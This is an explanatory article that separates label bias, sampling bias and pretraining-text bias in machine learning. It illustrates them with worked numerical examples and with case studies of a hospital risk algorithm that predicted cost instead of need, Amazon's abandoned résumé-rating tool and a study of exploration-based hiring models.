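# Label bias, sampling bias and pretraining-text bias: three ways training data biases AI systems

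## How labels, samples and text each bias a model

Machine learning builds software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules by hand. Lenders, hospitals and employers use it to predict things about people, and chatbots are built with it too. The examples come from human institutions and human writing, and a system fitted to them can serve one group of people worse than another. Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, distinguish two forms of this. In an outcome disparity, the predictions for a group differ from the distribution that the user considers ideal. For example, a captioning program writes "woman" too often when a picture contains an oven. In an error disparity, the system makes more mistakes about some people than about others. In public discussion, people call both "bias" and usually attribute them to biased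 data.

Biased training data can have several different faults. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with an invented scenario. An engineer builds a system that detects smiles in photographs and notices that it misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more images of women until the dataset has equal numbers of women and men, and the system gets better at detecting women's smiles. Her co-worker trains a model to predict which job candidates are suitable, using ratings that people gave to past candidates. His model picks far fewer women than men, so he also collects data on many more women, but the model's behaviour does not change. More data helped the smile detector because it had been trained on too few pictures of women. It did not help the candidate model because the problem was in the ratings,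 which stood in for actual qualification, and the women he added had the same kind of rating.

Suresh and Guttag (2021) revised the scenario in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, replacing the smile detector with a model that detects heart attacks. The model misses more cases in women until a researcher finds more records of women who had heart attacks. The hiring half stayed the same. They were arguing against treating different data problems as one, a habit that is easy to find. *A World Full of Stereotypes?*, a paper on how language software represents words, lists a photo app that mislabelled Black people, a passport system that told Asian applicants to open their eyes and a recruiting program that discriminated by gender, and describes all three as sensitivity to bias in the training data. Whether more data would have helped in each case depends on what was wrong with the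 existing data.

### What a model learns from

Supervised learning starts from a list of past cases. Each case has features, which are the facts the model will see, and a label, which is the outcome it learns to predict. For a loan-approval model the features might be income, occupation and debt history, and the label might be whether the person paid back an earlier loan. Training searches for a function that turns the features into a good guess at the label. Dignum and Bensch, in *Bias in Machine Learning*, give the most common recipe: choose the function f that makes the sum of (f(x) − y)² over all the cases as small as possible, where x stands for a case's features and y for its label. (They also point out that "bias" has an older and quite harmless meaning in the field. In 1980 Tom Mitchell used it for a learner's preference for some functions over others, without which it could only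 memorise its examples.)

Suppose 100 people have identical features, and 30 are labeled 1 and 70 are labeled 0. The model must give all of them the same score, q. The penalty is 30(1 − q)² + 70q², which is smallest when q is 0.3. So when people have the same features, the score that minimizes the penalty is the share of them labeled 1, whether or not those labels are correct.

Testing does not fix this, even though developers normally hold some cases back from training. In Suresh and Guttag's loan example, 600 of 1,000 people are used for training, 100 for choosing between candidate models and 300 for the final test. All 1,000 labels come from the same source, so if that source is wrong about women, a model that reproduces its mistakes will do well on the test.

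Language models learn by a variant of the same procedure. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes such a model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model goes through a huge body of text (a corpus) and predicts the next token at each point. The token that the writer used serves as the label, so nobody has to label the text by hand. The usual penalty is −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to that token, so the penalty is close to zero when q is near 1 and becomes very large as q approaches 0.

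Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on example answers and on preference labels, which record which of two answers a person or another model judged better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training techniques. Post-training can also add bias, because preference labels have skews of their own. For example, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) mentions a correlation with answer length among the known artefacts. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tracked one set of biases across training stages and found that pretraining and the first round of example answers together accounted for a large share, and that later stages added more.

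### The three routes in one notation

Take a person with features X who belongs to group A. Let Y* be the true target, which the model's user wants to predict, such as whether she is qualified. Let Y be the recorded label, such as the rating in her file. Let S be 1 if her record is in the training data and 0 otherwise.

The user wants the probability that Y* = 1 for a person with features X in group A. With plenty of data, a flexible model instead approximates the probability that Y = 1 for such a person among the people in the records (S = 1). The model therefore uses Y in place of Y* and those people in place of everyone, and either substitution can cause errors even when the other does not.

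**Label bias** occurs when the recorded label, Y, differs from the true target, Y*, by different amounts for different groups. "Arrested" stands in for "committed a crime", but police patrol some neighbourhoods more than others. "Diagnosed" stands in for "has the condition", but doctors miss some illnesses more often in women. A hospital that trains a model on patients' costs as a measure of how ill they are runs the same risk. Random errors, such as a clerk miscopying one file in twenty, make predictions worse but aren't label bias, because they are equally likely in every group.

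**Sampling bias** comes from learning only from cases where S = 1. The data may contain too few members of a group, which makes estimates for that group imprecise, or an untypical selection of them, so that the women in the records, for example, differ from women in general. The first problem can occur even when the sample mirrors the population exactly. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40, in which pregnant people may be only 5% and a model will be less reliable for them. Their example of a skewed selection is ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures long used to train image classifiers. About 45% of its images came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a classifier trained on it did worse at recognising, among other things, bridegrooms in pictures from India or Pakistan. Similarly, grammatical parsers trained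 on *Wall Street Journal* articles were most accurate on the language of middle-aged white men, who had written most of the articles.

**Pretraining-text bias** is a disposition that a language model acquires by learning to predict human writing. The notation has to be adapted here, since the cases are now passages of text instead of people. X is the text so far and Y is the next token. Y cannot be wrong in the way that a rating can, because the next token is whatever the writer wrote. Even if S included every page ever published, the slant would remain, because it lies in how people write. Y* applies only later, when someone asks the finished model about a person or a job. Shah and colleagues make the same separation for an earlier technology, word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it. They put "semantic bias" in its own category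 because the population is words in contexts. A corpus with equal numbers of male and female authors may still mention male doctors and female nurses more often than female doctors and male nurses.

Pretraining-text bias resembles both label bias and sampling bias. Text about engineers is a poor proxy for the engineers themselves, as in label bias, and the engineers people write about are not typical, as in sampling bias. Both descriptions are fair if the aim is to learn facts about engineers. They describe training less well, because the model's task was to predict the text, and it may have done that without any error.

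### An invented example, with numbers

Suppose an employer has records of 100 men and 100 women who applied for a job, and 50 in each group are actually qualified. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the model's only input is whether an applicant is a man or a woman. It should then estimate a 50% chance that an applicant from either group is qualified.

If the raters mark 40% of the 50 qualified women as unsuitable, the records show 30 suitable women in 100, and by the calculation above the model's score for women is 30%. Collecting more records of the same kind makes this estimate more precise, but it stays at 30%. The standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the value it would settle on with unlimited data) falls from about 4.6 percentage points with 100 women to 0.14 points with 100,000.

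Suppose instead that every label is right, but the data contain only 10 women, drawn at random from a large pool of applicants. The estimate is now 50% on average, with a standard error of about 16 points. About one such sample in six will contain three or fewer qualified women, giving an estimate of 30% or lower, at least as far off as the prejudiced raters' labels. Another one in six will overestimate the rate by at least as much. With 1,000 women, the standard error falls to 1.6 points and errors that large become very unlikely.

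An untypical selection can produce the same 30% as the raters did, even if every label is right and the records cover plenty of women. Suppose four out of every seven qualified women never got into the records, perhaps because they had better offers elsewhere. Of the original 100 women, about 21 qualified ones remain beside 50 unqualified ones, and 21 in 71 is about 30%. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, build formal models of the two processes. In under-representation bias, each true positive from the disadvantaged group stays in the data only with probability β. In labelling bias, each one turns into a negative with probability ν. They observe that dropping positives is functionally equivalent to over-representing negatives, so anyone who sees only the final proportions cannot tell which of the two happened.

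Real models use more than a person's sex, and whether bad labels change their decisions depends on how much the other features reveal. Suppose 90 women look qualified on paper and all of them are. If raters wrongly label 40% of the qualified women unsuitable, the records show 54 suitable and 36 unsuitable. A model that follows the majority still accepts all 90, although their score has dropped from 100% to 60%. If looking qualified is weaker evidence and only 60 of the 90 are qualified, the same raters leave 36 suitable and 54 unsuitable, and the model rejects all 90. Blum and Stangl show the same effect with missing records. When a third of the apparently qualified are not, and two thirds of the true positives are missing, the rule with the lowest error on the remaining data rejects the whole group. The same fault in the data may therefore change no decisions or lead the model to reject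 everyone in the group. Dignum and Bensch reach a similar conclusion from their survey of the literature, that bias in the process leading to a model may or may not become bias in the model.

To see how pretraining text biases a model, suppose that women are 15% of engineers but only 5% of the engineers who appear in a corpus. A base model has to predict the pronoun in a sentence about an engineer. If it gives "she" a probability of 15%, the true share, its average penalty per sentence is 0.249 (using natural logarithms). If it gives "she" 5%, the penalty is 0.199, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes the model towards 5% and away from the true share. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues more generally that if some simple rescaling of a model's probabilities would bring them closer to the frequencies in the text, it would also lower the penalty, so training has not finished.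 The paper adds that base models do tend to match frequencies in this way, but that models may drift from them after post-training, so the 5% figure is a prediction about the base model and not about the assistant that a company releases.

A model's output can be more skewed than the probabilities it predicts. If the program always prints the most likely word, it calls an engineer "he" every time, and a 5% share for "she" drops to zero. Shah and colleagues call such exaggeration overamplification and count it as a separate origin of bias, which can occur even when the labels and the sample have no faults. In one set of captioned images, 58% of the captions with a person in a kitchen mentioned women, and standard models trained on the set predicted women 63% of the time.

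### Questions that tell the routes apart

Based on these numbers, anyone examining a biased model could ask whether more data of the same kind, data on the missing group, or corrected labels would help.

| In the invented example | More data of the same kind | Data on the missing group | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters mark down 40% of qualified women | No, the estimate stays at 30% | No, if the same raters judge the new women | Yes, it returns to 50% |
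| Only 10 women in the data | Yes, but slowly | Yes, the error shrinks to 1.6 points at 1,000 women | No, they are right already |
| Four in seven qualified women are missing | No, the estimate stays near 30% | Yes, if it reaches the women who are missing | No, they are right already |
| Women are 5% of the engineers in a corpus | No, the figure stays at 5% | Text about women engineers would raise it | There is no separate label to correct |

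Collecting more data of the same kind adds women slowly because it adds men too. An employer who gets 10 women with every 100 men will have 1,000 women only when 10,000 men have applied, so seeking out women is easier. Adding text about women engineers also requires someone to decide whether women should be 15% of the engineers in the text, to match the true share, or 50%, so that the model doesn't guess an engineer's gender. Choosing 50% means building a corpus that differs from existing text, but Suresh and Guttag, in the 2021 version of their paper, accept that deliberate over- or under-sampling can counter an undesirable pattern in the world in this way.

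A developer can estimate whether more data would help before collecting any. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) train a model on increasingly large portions of the available data, measure the error for each group at each size, and fit a curve of the form αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of training cases. (Here β is the steepness of the curve and is unrelated to Blum and Stangl's β.) The first term shrinks as n grows, while δ is the error that would remain however much data was added. They tried this on 32,561 census records, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The model misclassified high-earning women as low earners more often than it did high-earning men, and the gap between those two error rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. According to the fitted curves, a gap of about 4 percentage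 points would remain even with unlimited data, as would a gap of about 8 points for the opposite mistake, classifying low earners as high earners.

Their medical data show why sampling bias can't be inferred from group sizes alone. They used doctors' and nurses' notes to predict death in hospital for 25,879 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. White patients made up 70.8% of the total, but Hispanic patients, at 3.4%, had the lowest error. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across the ethnic groups. Part of such a gap can arise because the features are less informative about one group. In that case, neither more patients nor better labels will close it, and the developer has to measure something new.

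Chen and colleagues have to leave biased labels out of their scope because their method measures error against the recorded label. On the employer's files, their curve would flatten as the model approached 30%, and nothing in it would show that the correct answer was 50%. A curve that is still falling is good evidence that the sample is too small, but a flat curve is compatible with everything else in the table. Detecting label bias requires information about Y* from outside the dataset, such as a second measurement or a record of how people actually did in the job.

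### How the routes fit the existing categories

Suresh and Guttag describe sampling and labeling as two functions: s selects the people who enter the data, and t turns the true target into the recorded label. Collecting more people changes s but doesn't fix a bad t, because t also produces the new people's labels, and choosing a new label doesn't fix a bad s. Anyone who repairs only s is assuming, often without noticing, that t was already acceptable.

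Problems with t are what they call measurement bias. That category also includes badly measured features, and label bias is the part of it that concerns outcomes. Problems with s are representation bias, which corresponds to sampling bias here. Pretraining-text bias fits best under historical bias, which by their definition can arise even when data is perfectly measured and sampled, if the world as it is or was leads the model to do harm. Their 2019 example is an image search for "CEO" in a year when 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives were women. The 2021 version instead uses word embeddings, which pick up the stereotypes of the decade their texts come from.

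The engineer example fits historical bias only loosely. Women make up 5% of the engineers in the corpus but 15% of engineers in the world, because of whom people choose to write about. Historical bias in the strict sense would start from the real 15%. Even a corpus with the correct figure would teach a model to associate engineering with men, and an employer who asks that model to compare two applicants does not want even a weak association.

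The terms are also used inconsistently. In research on language, "representation bias" can mean the stereotypes that a model encodes during pretraining, as in *On the Origins of Bias in NLP* (2023). Suresh and Guttag use it to mean nearly the opposite. They also categorize harms that arise after data collection: using a single model for groups that need different ones, evaluating a model with an unrepresentative test, and using a tool for a purpose it was not built for. The three routes cover only problems in the data.

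Several of these biases can affect the same model. Suresh and Guttag say that their categories can occur in any combination, and Shah and colleagues say that label bias and selection bias often interact and are then hard to distinguish. Suppose half of the qualified women are missing from the employer's records, and the raters mark down 40% of those who remain. The records then show 15 of 75 women as suitable, or 20%. Correcting only the labels raises the figure to 33%, while adding the missing women but keeping the same raters raises it to 30%. Someone who tried either remedy would see an improvement and might well conclude that they had found the cause, even though the figure was still far below the correct 50%.

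The cases from health care, hiring, lending, face analysis and language models bear on the claim that we can infer little about the other kinds of bias from evidence of one. If the claim is right, a proven case of bad labels in a hospital gives no particular reason to expect that a face dataset has too few dark-skinned women, or that a chatbot has learned a stereotype, and a remedy that worked in one place is no guide to the next. The differences in mechanism support the claim, as does Shah and colleagues' remark that methods proposed for one kind of bias often do not apply to another. But the three kinds may have a common cause, since the prejudice that lowers a woman's rating may also keep her from applying and shape what people write about her. Missing women and mislabelled women can also leave exactly the same 30% in the records.

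## A hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

The employer in the invented example could not have checked the raters' labels without a separate measure of who was qualified. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues could make the equivalent check in health care because they had records of patients' later health as well as their later costs. Their paper, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to find people who needed extra care. The algorithm predicted what patients would cost. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients.

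### How the hospital chose patients

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for people with complex illnesses. Patients in them get dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. This is expensive, so health systems rely on risk scores to decide whom to offer it to. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for the programme. If the score was above the 55th percentile, the patient's primary care doctor received some background information and considered whether to enrol them.

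The algorithm's features came from the previous year's insurance claims: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The manufacturer left out race. The recorded label, Y, was the patient's total medical spending in the following year, while the true target, Y*, was the patient's need for care.

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, covering 2013 to 2015. The data included 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for white patients, where a patient-year is one patient in one calendar year. The researchers linked each score to the patient's insurance claims, diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings.

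Simple comparisons between Black and white patients would not have suggested a problem. Black patients accounted for 12% of the patient-years but 18% of the people in the programme. Their average score was slightly higher, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th, and so was their average cost, at $8,442 against $7,540. But they were also much sicker. They had an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions against 1.20, a difference of 58%, while their costs were only 12% higher.

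### Same score, different health

The researchers therefore compared patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, 26.3% more than the 3.8 that white patients had.

A count of diagnosed conditions depends on doctors making the diagnosis. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis due to substandard care among the known faults of medical data. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap is larger than the count suggests. Laboratory values partly avoid this problem, although someone still has to order the test. They also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, which implies a 7.6% difference in mortality, based on evidence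 from clinical trials.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a programme without the gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

These figures are the percentage of the selected group who are Black. The paper's abstract describes them as the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help, which is easy to misread. Three per cent of all the patient-years is about 3,000, so the number belonging to Black patients would rise from roughly 530 to 1,400, or from about 4% to 12% of all Black patient-years.

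The 46.5% figure is also a better measure of the gap than of what a new algorithm could achieve. The simulation used patients' actual health, which a real algorithm would have to predict. It swapped patients in only one direction, so very sick white patients below the cut-off never gained a place.

### Why the score looked fair

A score is calibrated across two groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups. The condition is E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white], where Y is the outcome, R is the score and E is an average. The algorithm nearly met this condition for cost, so an auditor who had only the insurance claims would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

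The equality fails when Y* replaces Y, because the same illness leads to less spending on Black patients than on white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific conditions. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to reach the same predicted cost. Black patients also had less spending on inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

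The study does not establish why the costs differ, but it cites likely reasons from earlier research. Even with insurance, poorer patients can find it hard to get to a clinic or take time off work. Mistrust and discrimination may also contribute. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, and those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

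As with the employer's files, a larger sample of the same records would not have helped, because it would only have made the cost estimates more precise. The manufacturer had already trained the algorithm on national data, and it found the same bias when it repeated the researchers' analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, about 75 times as many as in the hospital's records. Adding only Black patients would not have solved the problem either, because the algorithm already predicted their costs well. If the training data had contained too few Black patients, those predictions should have been poor.

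For the same reason, the study provides no evidence about what happens to a group that is scarce in the training data. All the patients had insurance, so the study also cannot show how the score would have worked for uninsured people. The features were claims records, so the findings provide no evidence about what a language model learns from human writing.

Fitting the biased label more closely can increase the harm. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) demonstrated this in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, using a synthetic dataset of 48,784 patient-years that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They first trained a model to predict cost without using race. White patients cost more than Black patients with the same score, so someone who trusted the cost label might have tried to correct the model by adding race as a feature. When Mhasawade and colleagues added it, the two groups'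 costs at the 55th percentile became equal, but the gap in chronic conditions grew wider. A likely explanation is that the model could now predict lower costs for Black patients than for white patients with the same history, which lowered Black patients' scores.

Calibration is only one measure of fairness. Experiments that add one kind of bias at a time are better for showing which measures each kind distorts.

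### Retraining on other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues then tested the effect of the label. They trained three models on two thirds of their data, again without race, and changed only what each model predicted. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile in the remaining third of the data.

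| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the group nearly doubled from the first model to the third. The researchers describe the models' predictive performance as notably similar, which is accurate for avoidable costs but overstates the similarity for the other two outcomes. Compared with the cost model, the model trained on chronic conditions selected patients with about 40% more of those conditions and about a quarter less spending. A hospital trying to reach the sickest patients would prefer it even without considering race, though it would be less useful for controlling spending.

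Even so, 26.7% is far below the 46.5% in the simulation. A model trained on a better label still predicts illness from insurance claims, which contain less information about people who get less care.

The manufacturer ran its own test on far more patients. It kept the existing sample, features and training process, but changed the label from cost to an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. Before the change, Black patients in its national data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Afterwards the excess was 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Since only the label had changed, the improvement must have come from it.

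Human review made much less difference. Hospital staff enrolled 1.3% of the patient-years in the programme, and 19.2% of those belonged to Black patients. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.83). Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

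### Choosing and checking a proxy

Whether cost was the wrong label depends on the programme's purpose. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) distinguishes developers who use cost as a stand-in for future health needs from those who want to find expensive patients in order to reduce spending. For the second group, cost is the true target, so there is no label bias in the sense used here. Sick Black patients still lose places to healthier white ones, but the objection has to be to the programme's aim.

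Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, since the programme was partly meant to save money. It was also standard practice, and the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But the evidence suggests that care management programmes don't reduce costs overall and work mainly by preventing medical crises. Ideally, a hospital would select the patients who would benefit most. The developers assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs, and the study did not test that assumption. Chronic conditions are therefore also a proxy for benefit, though a closer one than cost.

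Labels less obviously tied to money can have the same fault. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a model that uses age, race or ethnicity and body mass index to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed a patient with diabetes. People who rarely see a doctor can have diabetes without a diagnosis. The model underestimated the risk of diabetes for every group, but especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

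It is hard to establish how common such labels are. In their later *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), Obermeyer and colleagues report that algorithms aimed at the wrong target are "far more common" in their work than the other type of bias they describe. They advise developers to focus on what the model predicts, because a model trained on a biased proxy will be biased whatever features it uses. Even if that is true, the features can affect how large the bias is. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) compares simple and complex models trained on future medical costs, judging them by how well they identify patients who will have at least three chronic diseases the following year. Leaving out some predictors can make such a model both more accurate and more equitable. This fits what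 happened when Mhasawade and colleagues added race.

Several later tools are meant to catch a bad label before anyone uses the model. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* has developers check whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method that compares candidate labels on a small sample, though developers can only compare labels that someone has recorded. A test on 1,024 patients, with equal numbers of Black and white people, used the same three labels as the original relabelling experiment: total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions.

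Mhasawade and colleagues leave open whether anyone can identify a biased proxy without an unbiased one to compare it with. In *Fairness On The Ground*, a Facebook paper, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) observe that researchers often acknowledge that labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias. Commercial secrecy is another obstacle, because outside researchers seldom get a company's scores, features and label together. Obermeyer and colleagues had all three, plus the health records. Their paper named neither the algorithm nor its developer, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, and eight of the largest American health insurers declined to comment on the results.

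Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the synthetic data to examine the score's errors in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* They converted the cost-based score into a prediction of chronic illness and grouped patient-years with similar features, giving most weight to the features that best predicted illness. They found no detectable error overall, but the score underestimated illness in the sickest third of patient-years and overestimated it in the rest. Black patients were over-represented in the sickest third, which accounts for part of the racial gap. Within that third, the score underestimated illness for both races, but a difference between Black and white patients remained. The cost label therefore disadvantaged very sick patients of either race, and Black patients in particular. These results add detail to the original finding but do not independently confirm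 it, because the synthetic data imitate records from the same hospital.

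## Hiring models trained on past applicants: Amazon's abandoned tool

The best-known case of bias in hiring software is a tool for rating job candidates that Amazon began building in 2014. Obermeyer and colleagues knew which outcome the hospital's algorithm predicted and could compare it with patients' health, but nobody outside Amazon can make a similar comparison for this tool. Almost everything the public knows about it comes from one Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which drew on five unnamed people familiar with the project.

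### What Reuters reported

Amazon set up a team in Edinburgh to automate the search for recruits. The team grew to about a dozen people and built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location. It taught the models to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool gave each candidate between one and five stars. The training data were résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men.

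By 2015 Amazon had realised that its ratings of applicants for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. They gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants listed, such as writing various kinds of code. According to only one of the five sources, they also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

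Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to these terms, but the sources said the models could still find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. Many other terms among the 50,000 could reveal an applicant's sex. Executives lost hope in the project, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

The same people said that, besides being biased, the models recommended unqualified candidates for all kinds of jobs because of faults in the data, and that the results were almost random. Some coverage left this out. For example, the headline of Meyer (2018) in Fortune, *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System*, gives discrimination as the only reason for the shutdown.

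Accounts of how Amazon used the tool differ slightly. The company said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied solely on them, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. Neither account shows that any woman was denied a job because of the tool.

Amazon kept working on automated hiring tools. One source told Dastin that a much reduced version of the abandoned tool was removing duplicate profiles from databases, and another said a new team was trying again, this time with a focus on diversity. ERE (2022), a trade publication for recruiters, described a leaked memo about an Amazon system called Automated Applicant Evaluation. In one undated article, Amazon describes using AI to match candidates to jobs, and in another it says it monitors its hiring tools for comparable outcomes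 across gender and race.

### Skewed decisions or too few women

Dastin reports that the system learned to prefer men because most of the résumés came from men. That sounds like sampling bias, but Dastin does not say what outcome the system was trained to predict, and a supervised model needs one. The outcome might have been whether Amazon interviewed the applicant, whether it hired them or how they later performed.

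If 9,000 men and 1,000 women had applied and Amazon had hired 5% of each, men would have been 90% of the people hired, but a model predicting the chance of being hired would give both groups 5%. Nothing in that data would lead it to mark down the word "women's". If recruiters had instead rejected 40% of the women they would otherwise have hired, simply for being women, the rate for women would have been 3% and the model would penalise the word because of the same label bias as in the invented employer's files.

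A shortage of women could produce the same penalty by chance. If the word "women's" appeared on 100 of the résumés, a fair process would lead to five hires on average. About one time in eight, two or fewer would be hired, and the model might learn to penalize the word. Eight or more hires would be about equally likely, so the model should also have learned to favor some terms associated with women. All the examples in the report disadvantage women, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Chance is still possible, because 500 models with 50,000 terms would produce many accidental penalties, and people worried about bias would remember the ones that hurt women.

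A mostly male pool would matter much more if the models scored résumés by their resemblance to the ones on file. A résumé mentioning a women's chess club would then score badly because few of those on file mentioned one. Goodman (2018) explains the tool in roughly this way in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union. But she describes the training data as the résumés of Amazon's existing engineers, while Dastin describes résumés submitted to the company, which would include those of rejected applicants. If Goodman is right, past hiring decisions determined whose résumés were on file, so prejudiced decisions and a shortage of female applicants could both have made the data more male.

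Goodman relied on the Reuters report, so her version is not independent evidence. Other retellings also changed details. *Automating Discrimination*, a law review article, refers to 500 attempts instead of 500 models, and Silicon Republic's *It turns out Amazon's AI hiring tool discriminated against women* (2018) describes all five sources as machine-learning specialists.

The table compares the reported details with what each explanation would lead us to expect.

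| Reported detail | Past decisions disadvantaged women | Few women, and the models predicted an outcome | Few women, and the models looked for similar résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties for "women's" and two women's colleges | Expected | Possible by chance | Expected |
| Preference for verbs common on men's résumés | Expected | Possible by chance | Expected |
| Little weight on common coding skills | Expected, since rejected applicants had them too | Expected, for the same reason | Unexpected, unless the models discounted common terms |
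| Nearly random results | Needs some further fault in the data | Expected if each of the 500 models had few examples | Expected if resemblance says little about ability |

Publicly available evidence is not enough to determine which explanation is right. Past decisions that disadvantaged women would be the simplest explanation for the penalties, but nobody has published evidence of such decisions at Amazon. To decide, an investigator would need to know what outcome the models predicted and how often it occurred for men and women with similar résumés. Dastin notes that Amazon did not disclose the share of women in its technical workforce. The arithmetic does show that a mostly male pool is not a sufficient explanation unless we also know how the models used it.

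### A firm whose hiring records researchers could study

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) uses the kind of records that are missing for Amazon. A large American company provided 88,666 applications, submitted between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. The records include each applicant's race or ethnicity, gender, education and work history, whether the firm interviewed them, and whether it hired them.

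Recruiters at the firm rejected 95% of applicants on their applications alone. About 10% of interviews led to a hire. Li and colleagues wanted to predict whether the firm would hire an applicant if it interviewed them, but they could see this outcome only for applicants who were interviewed. This is the problem of selective labels, which lenders also face because they observe repayment only for loans they approved.

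Li and colleagues trained their models only on applicants whom the firm had interviewed, of whom there were 2,617 in 2016 and 2017. Developers often train on all applicants instead, either by predicting the recruiter's interview decision or by treating everyone without an interview as a failure. Li and colleagues rejected both methods because they treat the recruiter's decision as correct. If Amazon's team used either method, the labels would have reflected any prejudice among its recruiters.

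The researchers compared two models on the 39,947 people who applied from 2018 onwards. A supervised model scored applicants by their estimated chance of being hired. An exploration model started from the same estimate but added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × B

B = √((X − X̄)′V⁻¹(X − X̄))

Here X is the list of an applicant's features, X̄ is the average list, and V measures how much the features vary in the training data, added up over all the cases. B is therefore large for people with unusual features, and it shrinks as similar people enter the data. Suppose, for simplicity, that the only feature is whether someone has a certain degree, and that 50 of the 1,000 people in the training data have it. A new applicant with the degree gets a bonus of 0.27, and one without it gets 0.01. If the data grow to 10,000 people, 500 of them with the degree,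 the larger bonus falls to 0.09.

Both models chose as many people as the firm's recruiters had interviewed. After every 100 applicants, the researchers added the new outcomes to each model's training data and retrained it. They could add outcomes only for people whom both the model and the recruiters had selected, since nobody knew how the others would have done.

### Whom each method selected

| | All applicants | Recruiters | Supervised model | Exploration model |
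|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 58.2% | 56.8% | 55.5% | 42.6% |
| White | 28.5% | 33.8% | 40.2% | 33.0% |
| Black or Hispanic | 13.3% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women | 34% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Estimated share the firm would hire | not estimated | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Two thirds of the applicants in the training period were men, yet the supervised model selected a larger share of women than the recruiters did. A mostly male pool therefore does not always produce a model that marks women down. The comparison with Amazon is limited because women may have made up a far smaller share of applicants there, and because women were 34% of the people hired in this study. The models also used a modest set of coded facts, such as degrees and previous employers, rather than tens of thousands of words.

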